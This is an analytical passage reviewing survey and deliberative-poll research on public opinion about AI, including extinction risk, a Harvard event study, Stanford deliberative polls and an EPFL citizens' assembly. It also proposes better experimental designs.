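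No published experiment on catastrophic AI risk appears to report participants' opinions months later. The most relevant recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), at least exposed people to counterarguments. It surveyed the audience of a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, a physics lecturer, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

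Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys that asked them to estimate the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
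| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers with thin opinions would produce this pattern, but so would newcomers whose opinions were good for the information they had and who then learned something the others already knew. A lower starting point does not explain why newcomers moved more, because familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the event. The expert row represents two people changing their answers. People reported their familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion may have altered how much they thought they had known.

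Kestin and Soares argue that people really updated their beliefs, because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. Confidence rose most among people with little familiarity with the topic, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. But an hour with one persuasive advocate could also raise both estimates and confidence. Kestin raised objections, but Soares could answer them, and no opponent argued the other side. The study had no control group or follow-up, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. A stronger version would randomly assign people to hear a sceptic, an advocate or both, and survey them again after six months.

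### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Deliberative polls are designed to show what people would think if they had time to consider a subject properly. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, then give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question experts with opposing views, and take the survey again. Average opinions often change substantially, and participants usually know more afterwards.

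A control group that answers both surveys without taking part makes it possible to remove the effect of news in between:

effect of deliberation = change among participants − change in control group

If the share worried about extinction fell from 60 to 45 percent among participants and from 60 to 57 percent in the control group (invented figures), deliberation reduced it by 12 points.

Most deliberative polls on AI come from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. It describes four of them in *Navigating the Future of AI*, *AI Wearables*, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* and *People Shaping AI*. None was about catastrophic risk.

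| Poll | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Community Forum | 1,545 in four countries | Chatbots |
| Meta forums on wearables | 550 in the US and India | Privacy and user control |
| National deliberation, October 2025 | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 | A Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | AI agents |

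In the Industry-Wide Forum, participants were wary of letting AI agents handle medical or financial tasks, but became open to it if they could approve each action first. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes another poll, with a control group, in which people became more supportive of AI in public decision-making after learning about specific uses. Both results concern AI under human supervision, so they don't suggest that deliberation would make people less worried about extinction.

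The organisers may have influenced the choice of subject. Meta was a partner in three of the four polls, and companies such as Microsoft and Oracle joined it in the Industry-Wide Forum. Their interest in product rules is enough to explain why they would fund such events, and outside academics and nonprofits checked the forum's briefing materials for balance. But participants in a deliberative poll answer a fixed list of questions, a limit that *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out. If extinction isn't on the list, the results won't include participants' opinions on it, even if they are worried about it.

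In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at the technical university EPFL, in a citizens' assembly that let them write their own proposals. In a survey of 734 people beforehand, 63 percent were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) lists the assembly's final proposals, but none deals with losing control of an advanced system. They cover a federal AI office, retraining, labels for human work, copyright and cybercrime. The participants come closest in the preamble, where they call for limits on autonomous decisions by AI and describe it as a "good servant, bad master".

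That gap could mean concern about uncontrollable AI was shallow and gave way to practical matters once people had time to think. It could also mean the subject hardly came up. According to the EPFL AI Center, the opening lecture explained AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs and open models, and two members of parliament then discussed subjects including data security and regulation. The participants may also have thought Switzerland could do little about laboratories in California. Only a record of the group discussions would show whether they considered the danger and set it aside.

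The participants also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end. The change was statistically significant among the 39 who completed the exit survey, but the published summary doesn't include its size or any mention of a control group. The change could as easily have come from spending four days with enthusiastic experts as from careful thought.

At least one group has discussed whether AI poses a serious threat to humanity. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* records the group's five-week inquiry, which began in October 2025. One participant argued that even a risk of 2 or 5 percent would be unacceptable. The participants had volunteered, so their conclusions don't indicate what the public would decide. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development that would represent humanity's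 diversity and be independent of AI laboratories and national governments.

If such an assembly met and its members changed their minds, the size of the change would not show why. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, suggest checking whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. If everyone becomes less worried by the same amount, people who agreed before still agree, and the likely cause is something they all heard. If some become more worried and others less, they probably drew different conclusions, either from the same evidence or from different conversations in their small groups.

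Organisers could test the effect of the briefing material by preparing two versions, one written by people who think extinction likely and one by people who think it very unlikely, with each side checking the other's facts. They would then randomly assign one version to each small group. Suppose 50 percent of participants are worried at the start. If worry rises to 65 percent with the first version and falls to 35 percent with the second, opinions were weakly grounded and the briefing determined which way they moved. If it settles near 40 percent with both, the result depends much less on who wrote the briefing. To find out whether the new opinions last, organisers would have to question the participants again later. Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* describes an experiment that followed up with participants after a year, during the US midterm elections.
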